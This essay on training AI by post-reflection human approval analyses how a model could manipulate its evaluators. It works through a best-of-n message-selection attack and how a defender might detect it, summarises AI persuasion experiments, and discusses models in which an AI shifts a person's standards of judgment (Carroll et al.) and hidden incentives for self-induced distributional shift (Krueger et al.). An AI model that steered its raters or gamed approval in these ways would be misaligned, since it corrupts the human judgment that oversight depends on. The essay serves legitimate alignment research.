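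Carlsmith describes a highly capable AI that is unsure whether some way of dealing with a person would be manipulative, and considers asking her. It can predict that she will give one answer if it explains the situation one way, and the opposite answer if it explains it another way. Once the AI knows this, asking her amounts to choosing her answer, and a better reading list would not solve the problem. Carlsmith thinks philosophers understand manipulation poorly outside obvious cases like brainwashing, and he lists emotional rhetoric among the unclear cases.

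The panel could face the same difficulty. Suppose it approves pig experiments after a week of reading that began with the patients, but rejects them after a week that began with the pigs. If further reading changes neither verdict, there may be no single semi-ideal view to measure distance from. The model has to begin with something, and training will favour whichever opening earns more approval.

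### An attacker, a defender and an ideal judgment

Christiano took a more hopeful view in a 2021 online exchange with Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy. Christiano had imagined a future in which automated systems examine his messages before he reads them and tell him the intended effect of each one.

Dai asked how such systems would cope with an attacker who tells an AI assistant to talk to Christiano, possibly over a very long time, to maximise the chance that he adopts a certain moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The messages would look like normal philosophical conversation. They might well contain an error that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect, because nobody yet knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy.

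Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally sophisticated defender will have the same expectation about that message. In his simple model, $I$ is the judgment a person would reach by some idealised process of deliberation, and $V$ is the judgment she reaches after reading the attacker's message $m$. Her own AI, the defender, uses $V$ only as evidence in forming $\hat I$, its best estimate of $I$.

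Suppose the defender knows everything the attacker knows, which we can call $K$. Before sending the message, the attacker can work out where it should expect the defender's estimate to end up:

$$E[\hat I \mid K,m]=E\big[\,E[I \mid K,m,V]\,\big|\,K,m\big]=E[I \mid K,m]=E[I \mid K].$$

The first step uses the fact that $\hat I$ is the defender's best estimate given the message and the person's reaction. The second uses a standard rule of probability: the average of a well-formed estimate over all the person's possible reactions equals the estimate made before seeing her reaction. The last step holds because the attacker chose the message using only $K$, so the choice adds no information about $I$, and because reading the message doesn't change $I$. The result is the same whichever message the attacker sends. An attacker can still push the person's judgment in a predictable direction, but the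 defender will know that this has made the person's judgment less informative and will discount it.

The argument is sound if its premises hold, and Christiano acknowledged where they might not. Nobody has defined the ideal process. An AI that defers to people may not be free to treat their judgments as mere evidence and overrule them. An attacker may also know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

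Post-reflection approval departs from the model in a more basic way, because the reward is $V$ itself. Nobody in the training loop computes $\hat I$, so nothing discounts the influence. A developer could try to add a defender, but the defender would have to estimate what the panel would ideally conclude, and the developer set up the panel because no one knew how to estimate that directly.

Tarsney also argues that defenders have an advantage, because it is usually easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would endorse on reflection than away from them. A defender can present the missing information and give people time, while someone misleading them has to keep them from finding it and keep a growing set of falsehoods consistent. Tarsney points out that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. But a model that misleads using only true statements has no falsehoods to keep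 consistent, and in philosophy the missing information may be an objection that nobody has thought of yet.

Dai also worried about the defence. If a filter flags anything that an uninfluenced person would be unlikely to say, someone who has honestly changed his mind might be warned by his own AI that other people's filters will flag him for saying so. Moral progress would then depend on which views the filters treat as likely. Christiano replied that he would rather have the defender look at the effects of what someone says than guess whether an attack has compromised the speaker. This avoids punishing people for saying surprising things, but it requires the defender to know which effects are bad.

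### Picking the best of four messages

Christiano and Dai ended their exchange by discussing an attack in which the attacker samples a few things that a person might plausibly say and sends the one that most favours the desired conclusion. Each message is natural, and only the choice among them is biased.

Measure a person's view by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability she gives the conclusion. A score of 0 means 50 per cent. Suppose each message shifts her score by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical shift is tiny, from 50 per cent to about 52.5. Over 20 unselected messages the shifts mostly cancel, and her final score has a standard deviation of

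$$0.1\times\sqrt{20}\approx 0.45.$$

Now let the attacker draw four messages each time and send the most favourable. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the largest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so each message adds about 0.10. These shifts all tend to point the same way, and after 20 messages they come to

$$20\times 1.03\times 0.1\approx 2.1.$$

She started at 50 per cent and is now at about 89 per cent. A chance shift of one standard deviation would have taken her to about 61 per cent.

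None of the messages looks unusual by itself, since about 15 per cent of unselected messages would shift her by at least as much. A defender can detect the steering more easily by adding up the shifts. After four messages, the expected total is about twice the spread that chance would produce, and after nine it is about three times that spread. This agrees with Christiano's expectation that a defender would notice, after a few instances, that the errors kept pushing the same way.

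However, that calculation assumes the defender knows that natural messages shift her by zero on average. If the considerations favour the conclusion, honest messages might shift her by 0.10 each and move her just as far. Christiano conceded this point. A capable defender can tell which of two messages favours the conclusion more, but it may be unable to tell a suspiciously favourable message from a discussion that is rationally moving towards it, because only the attacker saw the unsent messages.

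He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know that you and your AI do not, or when you want to defer to a process that involves those people. Post-reflection approval is close to the second situation, since its purpose is to defer to human reflection.

The developer of the panel's loop is at least better placed than Christiano's defender, because the developer can still run the model as it was before training and compare its answers with the trained model's. The comparison would show in which direction training has moved the answers. But better reasoning would also move them, so someone would still have to judge how much of the change was an improvement.

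The example also favors the hypothetical attacker by assuming that it predicts each message's effect perfectly, that the effects add up without fading, and that the reader never becomes more resistant. If the attacker's predictions correlated only 0.2 with the real effects, 20 messages would add about 0.4, slightly less than the chance spread.

### How much optimisation a judgment has to survive

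The result depends heavily on how many messages the attacker chooses from. Picking the better of two would add 1.1 over the conversation, and picking the best of a hundred would add 5.0. Carlsmith argues more generally that an AI's values and instructions need to withstand only as much optimisation as an AI at a given level of capability will actually apply to them. He expects it to help if the AI doesn't maximise the concepts involved. For instance, an AI can regulate its behaviour by a concept of honesty without trying to be as honest as possible, which gives it less reason to look for strange cases that only technically count as honest.

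This standard is sensible for many instructions. It is less reassuring for post-reflection approval, because training is designed to maximise that approval. A developer would need to know how much optimisation the panel's judgment can withstand, and stop before reaching that limit.

Dai, the commenter who replied to Carlsmith that human evaluations do not look safe under superhuman optimisation, had other doubts too. He was not convinced that existing or foreseeable methods can make up for slow, expensive human feedback or for the lack of any ultimate check in philosophy. He worried that an AI might seem philosophically competent while lacking important parts of how people do philosophy. He also thought that philosophers disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would then have to either impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole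 range, and he found neither option attractive.

The objection about disagreement seems to me the hardest for Carlsmith to answer, because it applies even without any optimisation. Two panels from different traditions could both reflect under excellent conditions and endorse opposite views. An answer that steers one panel might bring the other closer to its own considered judgment.

Neither Carlsmith nor Dai says how much optimisation human reflection can withstand. In another discussion in 2021, Dai and Christiano considered the broader question of how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose by deliberating badly. Dai said it could easily be more than half. Christiano guessed about 10 per cent from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from harder ones. Dai took this to mean that Christiano expected almost everyone to abandon bad ideas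 eventually, and asked what evidence there was for that.

### What large persuasion experiments found

Experiments on political persuasion provide some evidence about how far AI can move people's views and how long the effect lasts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to win them over to a particular side, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 positions, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect of a conversation as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

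One part of the study closely resembles the message-selection attack, though selection had a far smaller effect than in the invented case. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. With commercial models, which had already gone through their developers' own training, it added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for selection to make much difference.

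It also made the open-source models slightly less accurate, lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Accuracy fell further with the most persuasive of eight prompts, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. That prompt produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. With that prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other prompts, the model made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate.

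The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it keeps adding information.

These findings are a problem for a panel of careful readers, because the most effective technique was to supply a lot of evidence, which careful readers value. Checking the claims would catch the false ones, but the researchers' accuracy scores don't measure what a model left out, so a selectively framed answer would get a perfect score if every sentence in it were true.

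*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

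Participants were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. However, they were judging during a short conversation and didn't have a week to look anything up. Evaluators who lack the facts are a problem for any kind of approval training, but these participants could often have found the facts with a search.

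Both studies also measured how much of the persuasive effect lasted. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

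Waiting seems to weaken persuasion, but a week may not be enough to remove most of it. Velez and colleagues warn that survey experiments of this kind probably exaggerate AI's influence on democracy, since people rarely have long political conversations with chatbots unless paid to. That reasoning doesn't apply to the panel, whose job is to read the answer.

It is also unclear why the effects faded. Participants may have thought the issue over and found the arguments weak, or they may have forgotten them. Thinking the issue over would protect a panel that spends its week checking the answer more than it protected these participants, but forgetting would protect it less, because the panel would still have the answer in front of it when it voted.

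## What happens when the standard of judgment itself can change

The persuasion experiments measured how far a conversation moved people towards agreeing with a political statement. A panel member who spends a week considering an argument about experiments on pigs can also change what she looks for in a moral argument. She may begin the week thinking that animal pain counts for little beside human health, and end it thinking that any defence of the experiments must justify that pain. Reflection is supposed to allow such changes, but she then uses her new standard to judge the answer that helped her form it.

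*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's priorities among values shift temporarily towards a personal focus after they interact with language models. If such shifts are short-lived, some will pass before the panel votes. A standard that a member adopts because an argument persuaded her may last longer.

### A model in which the person's standard can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, in which a fixed reward function scores each step an agent takes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the reward function can change, including through the AI's own actions.

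The dynamic-reward model has a set of world states, $S$, a set of cognitive states the person can be in, $\Theta$, and a set of actions the AI can take, $A$. A transition rule, $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, gives the probability that the next world state is $s'$ and the next cognitive state is $\theta'$ if the AI takes action $a$ when the current states are $s$ and $\theta$. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, the person's standard of evaluation while she is in that state.

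A cognitive state includes anything in the person that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues group these together because current methods of learning rewards from feedback don't separate them either. A system that learns from clicks, for instance, may treat clickbait as what people prefer. The grouping is crude for the panel because it counts both learning that a drug trial failed and coming to care more about pigs as changes in a member's cognitive state.

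Each standard a person could hold can also score actions that the AI takes while she holds a different one. For example, she can condemn in advance what she would approve of if a cult recruited her. A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by every standard the person could come to hold. The developer then has to decide which standard counts, after which the problem can be rewritten mathematically as an ordinary one with a fixed reward.

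### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If it does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. The AI's actions score as follows under Bob's two standards.

| Standard | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original standard | 10 | −100 |
| His standard as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

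The AI should never show him the theories by his original standard but should always show them by his new one, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Let $\theta_0$ be Bob's cognitive state at the start, $\theta_t$ his state at step $t$, and $\theta_H$ his state after the last of $H$ steps. A developer could score the AI by Bob's initial standard, by the standard he holds at each moment, or by his final standard:

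$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}.$$

Scored moment by moment, the first act of influence costs 100 points, because Bob still has his original standard when it happens. Each later act earns 100. Constant influence therefore earns $-100+100(H-1)$, and doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two steps that is 0 against 20, so the AI should leave Bob alone. Over three steps it is 100 against 30, and the gap keeps growing. (An appendix table in the paper lists the influence as optimal at every horizon, but these payoffs support the main text, which says that it becomes worthwhile at the third step.)

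The totals for three steps show how much depends on the choice of standard.

| Scored by | Do nothing | Influence at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Initial standard | 30 | −300 |
| Standard at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Final standard | 30 | 300 |

One could object that if Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that if the original Bob may make his scores more extreme to block the change, the converted Bob may do the same to bring it about, and neither ever has reason to stop. Moment-by-moment scoring adds up numbers from two versions of Bob as though they used the same scale, and nothing in the feedback guarantees that they do.

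### Why post-reflection approval resembles the final standard

The panel votes at the end of its week, using whatever standards its members hold by then, so post-reflection approval is closest to scoring by the final standard. Carroll and colleagues classify ordinary RLHF the same way, if each small piece of text the model produces counts as a step, because a rater judges the answer after it has influenced her state of mind.

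One argument for using the final standard is that people's wants and judgments generally improve over time, which is also why the panel gets a week. The weakness is that the initial standard is ignored. If Bob judges the AI only after it has converted him, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, so influence is optimal even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

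Philosophers have argued over the same test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off by her own later judgment. Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge can corrupt that later judgment, and suggested requiring the person's approval before and after the nudge.

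Bob's case exaggerates the danger for a panel, because the AI controls his state of mind completely. Suppose instead that Bob has a week to look into the theories, and that by the end they have won him over with probability $p$. If they have, he scores the AI's action at 100, and if they haven't, at −100. The expected score is

$$100p-100(1-p)=200p-100,$$

which beats the 10 points for doing nothing only if $p$ is above 0.55. A week of checking could easily bring $p$ below that. But the AI can choose among many theories, and training would favour those most likely to survive the week. Some would survive because they are true, others because they are hard to refute.

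An answer can also gain approval by making its readers more lenient. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that can either do nothing or influence a person's standard of judgment. The person's original standard gives 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influence, while the new standard gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influence. Under both standards, doing nothing scores higher. Carroll and colleagues use this example to argue against moment-by-moment scoring, but scoring by the person's final standard fails too. Over one step, influence scores 20 because the person ends up with the new standard, while doing nothing scores only 5 because the person keeps the original one.

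An answer written for the panel about pig experiments might include a passing claim that nobody should expect a moral argument to overcome the strongest objection to it. Panel members who accept this claim will approve more answers of every kind, including that one. They might still rank a better-reasoned answer above it, but the developer asked only whether they approved.

### Freezing the initial standard

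Scoring by the initial standard avoids this problem, because the AI can't change the score of a given act by changing Bob's standards. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects his feedback, the optimal policy is to keep showing him the theories. If he recovers his original outlook, the optimal policy is to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

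They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man called Charlie at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. Collecting new feedback later may not help, because by then he may repeat the preferences the chatbot has reinforced.

Scoring answers by a panel's initial standard would do similar damage in moral philosophy. If members start out thinking that animal pain hardly matters, an answer that shows them why it might matter gets a low score, however good the argument. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same risk for a whole society, where widely used systems with fixed targets could hold people to old values and slow moral change. Slower change is a loss only if the newer values are better, but a system with a fixed target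 would slow improvements and mistakes alike.

Judging an AI by a person's initial standard can still reward it for influencing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about a man, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate that life and rate every step of it at −10. By his initial standard, the AI should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

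The AI has no instrumental control incentive on Derek's later standards, because they don't affect its reward. It influences them as a side effect of pursuing his ambition. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's standards develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing.

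### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table gives the optimal behaviour in two of their examples, assuming that Bob starts with his original standard, Derek starts with his ambition, and the AI acts over at least three steps, except where the objective covers only the next step.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | Bob | Derek |
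|---|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | By the standard held at each step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final | By the standard held at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial | By the standard held at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts | By the standards the person would have held without the AI | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained | Moment by moment, but the AI may not alter how standards develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
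| Short-sighted | By the present standard, counting only the next step | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged | By one standard that the developer considers correct | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
| ParetoUD | By every reachable standard, none of which may rate the AI's policy below inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The privileged objective is the natural choice for making considered judgment the standard, though considered judgment is still difficult to define. This objective can also lead the AI to move people away from the privileged standard, as in Derek's case if the developer chose his ambition as that standard.

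Scoring by natural shifts allows people to change their minds, but only as they would have without the AI. A developer might approximate this with a second panel that spends a week reflecting on pig experiments without seeing the model's answer. Its members would miss any good argument found only in that answer, so the objective doesn't reward the AI for helping people improve their standards.

The views people reach on their own are also partly noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. Although nobody tried to influence them, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. Their answers were less stable for pairs that involved more trade-offs.

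Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they found that people's choices alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. Quick choices between invented patients may well be less stable than views a panel has worked on for a week.

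Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid influence in both of the table's cases, and they do so by having the AI do nothing. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, inaction was the only policy the constrained objective allowed.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could reach. From these, it picks one that no other beats by one standard without doing worse by another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career.

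On moral questions, there will often be no answer that takes a side and satisfies both the earlier and later standards. A member who ends the week opposed to all animal experiments may reject any answer defending them, though at the start of the week the same member would have rejected any answer attacking them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in many real situations, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness.

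### The optimisation horizon

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which training counts reward. In Bob's case, moment-by-moment scoring favours influence only when the horizon is at least three steps, which suggests keeping it short. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite cases with two standards, where the AI's actions have predictable effects and a change of standard is permanent. Suppose the long-run average reward after the change, measured by the new standard, is higher than the best average the AI could get without causing the change. Then, with a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal under moment-by-moment scoring causes the change.

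A longer horizon also makes new kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system trained over five steps can't discover that doing so raises its score.

But a system with a short horizon ignores the later harm its influence does. Clickbait wins more engagement than ordinary news at first, then leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They add that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn how to addict its users.

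Shortening the horizon can likewise create an incentive for influence. In one constructed case, the AI earns 1 point per step by doing nothing. If it begins to exert influence, it can't stop. It then loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and earns 9, 8, 7 and so on in the steps after that, with the reward eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence | Better policy |
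|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |
| 10 steps | 10 | 24 | Influence |
| 20 steps | 20 | −11 | Do nothing |

Influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore introduce the incentive.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Some recommenders choose one item at a time, picking whichever they predict will lead to the longest viewing session. If the developer keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that explicit long-term planning would find. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the system's effective horizon is the longest period its measure of success covers.

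The panel's loop works in a similar way. Although the developer scores each answer separately, the verdict comes a week later and reflects everything the answer has done to the panel by then. Replacing ten-second ratings with weekly verdicts therefore lengthens the effective horizon. Flattery should raise scores less, just as clickbait is rewarded less over a longer period, but influence that takes days to work, such as affecting which books members read next, starts to raise scores.

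### When influence is wanted

Some AI systems are meant to change people, such as the educational assistants and therapy chatbots that Carroll and colleagues mention. An AI that does moral philosophy well should sometimes change its readers' standards too. A developer would like an objective that rewards welcome changes and penalises the rest.

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general rule based on the model's structure can do this. Their example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to times when she is tired.

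Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change her state just as they change his. Yet many people would welcome the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. Any rule based only on the numbers and the transitions must treat the two cases alike, so if those reactions are right, it gets at least one case wrong. Carroll and colleagues admit that Diana's case is open to dispute, because she may be entitled to an evening on the sofa. They also accept that a fuller description might distinguish her from Bob, but they doubt that feedback from real people would reliably supply it.

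Kanwal and Tran view influence more positively. They hold that it is unavoidable and not bad in itself, because people form their preferences through interaction with tools, institutions and each other. Preferences change over time in their model, as in the dynamic-reward model, but their model records beliefs separately from preferences. This would let a developer distinguish a panel member who has learned a new fact from one who has acquired a new value. They also propose limits on how an AI may change a person while trying to serve her well-being.

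One of these limits, inner coherence, concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. If $D(\theta_t,s_t)$ measures the conflict at step $t$, given her circumstances and beliefs $s_t$, the AI must keep the total within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, can give later conflict less weight.

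A limit like this gives a developer options beyond the initial and final standards, but it can be a misleading test of moral reflection. A good argument about animal pain may leave a member torn for days between her sympathy for pigs and her commitment to medical research, while a committed conspiracy theorist may feel no conflict at all. Kanwal and Tran offer coherence as one of several limits, and also want changes in values to be reflectively endorsed and grounded in evidence. Somebody would still have to choose how much incoherence to tolerate and decide what counts as reflective endorsement.

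*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how language models can disempower their users, gives working criteria for that decision. It counts a change of values as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. These criteria could work well for many real conversations, because people often notice and regret adopting a view that isn't theirs. They work less well when the influence succeeds completely, because a converted Bob who had spent a week reading about the theories could sincerely say that he had thought them over and made them his own.

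## When training turns the incentive into behaviour

An AI that would gain points by converting Bob still has to learn that doing so raises its score. Whether an incentive changes behaviour depends on the learning algorithm, how the developer runs it, and how the model behaved before training.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the data they later receive. They call this auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a news recommender that shows inflammatory articles may drive moderates away, and the clicks of the remaining readers may be easier to predict. It can also change what a given reader likes, since people tend to find a false story more believable once they have seen it before.

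The shift is not always harmful. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. But the news recommender's designers wanted better predictions about the readers they already had, and the recommender can become more accurate without getting better at predicting those readers.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would adopt that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, the incentive is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another behaviour would improve the score more.

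Researchers routinely hide one incentive. A model would do better on a test if it had memorised the answers, so they keep the test out of its training data. The incentive still exists, but training cannot teach the model to act on it.

Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences is also different from rewarding a system for keeping those preferences the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, because they don't want to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

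In the panel's loop, the reward arrives after members have reflected, so ordinary training can teach the system to steer them during the week. But if an answer makes members more lenient for months, training on separate verdicts gives that answer no credit for the approvals that later answers receive. The system may therefore not learn to produce lasting leniency, even though it has an incentive to.

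### Two unit tests

A learner in a complicated environment may ignore an incentive only because it is too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals. They call these environments unit tests, after the checks programmers write for small pieces of code. To pass, a learner must ignore an opportunity to improve its future scores by changing its own circumstances.

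In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers, $X$ and $Y$, in every round, and its loss is the squared error of its guesses. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for $Y$, the next $X$ is exactly 0. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on $Y$ and removes all variance from the next $X$. If $Y$ has a variance of 1 and $X$ normally does too, making this guess every round lowers the average total error per round from 2 to about 1.25.

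In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round a full point better. Steady cooperation therefore earns 0 per round, and steady defection earns −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, which should make it defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the learner gives up reward now to improve the conditions it will face later.

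Ordinary learners almost always passed. In the prediction test, they used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its error. In the dilemma, they used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a further process that selects among learners. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the size of each learning step. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners.

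The rewards and errors were the same as before, but learners in large populations now often failed. They guessed high for $Y$ in the prediction test and cooperated in the dilemma. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that invests in its future and scores well, and selection then copies that learner. Shorter intervals also raised the failure rate because selection happened more often.

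### Why selection revealed the incentive

One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the learners do. A learner that optimizes only for the current round counts the immediate loss from cooperating but not the later benefit, whereas a process that compares learners after several rounds can count both.

Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward of the last $T$ rounds. As predicted, learners cooperated when $T$ was greater than 1 but not when it was 1.

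Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every round. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between a learner's present policy and its past moves. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is probably already receiving the benefit. Selection on current reward alone then favours cooperators.

They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so selection copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, and the original defector earns −½. Selection then replaces the original with the copy, which changes nothing because both defect. In the following round, both defectors earn −½ by the table above, less than the cooperators' 0, so selection begins to replace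 them with cooperators. Defection spreads briefly and then dies out, although no step uses information from more than one round back.

To study the correlation by itself, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Their learner counted only the current round's reward and acted at random a tenth of the time. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, so the learner would defect.

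But the learner tends to repeat its last action. When it switches from cooperating to defecting, it earns ½ once and −½ for each further defection. The estimate for defecting falls until the learner goes back to cooperating, which earns −1 in the first round and 0 in each later round. This can keep the two estimates close together, and the learner cooperates most of the time.

In three of the five runs the paper shows in most detail, the learner cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Ten of 30 runs failed, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. The researchers gave each learner an unusual start, with one artificial memory of defecting and losing half a point, and with its previous move set to cooperation. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect, so we can't infer much about Q-learning in general from the failure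 rate. But the runs show that correlation can be enough to cause the failure, with no outer loop and no reward for looking ahead.

### Simulated news recommenders

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will click. Showing a user an article at the top of the page makes users of that type more interested in similar articles. Users also become more likely to return if the top article interests them. The recommender therefore changes its audience however the researchers train it, and the experiment measures whether an outer loop makes that change faster or larger.

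The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. In the version with an outer loop, they compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst with copies of the best. Accuracy rose faster in this version. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the audience.

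The extra shift appeared only when recommenders were more than 60 per cent accurate. At low accuracy, the outer loop was associated with less shift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can respond to the incentive. If so, a developer who tests a weak model and finds no steering learns little about a stronger one trained the same way. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of strength here. A uniform audience is easier to predict, so some recommenders may have become accurate by changing their users.

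The pattern held only when the service started with a roughly even mix of users and that mix changed faster than individual interests did. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender whose objective was to maximise clicks over a whole session, which gave it an incentive to look ahead. In their terms, a system could learn to tamper if changing users' preferences would raise its reward. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

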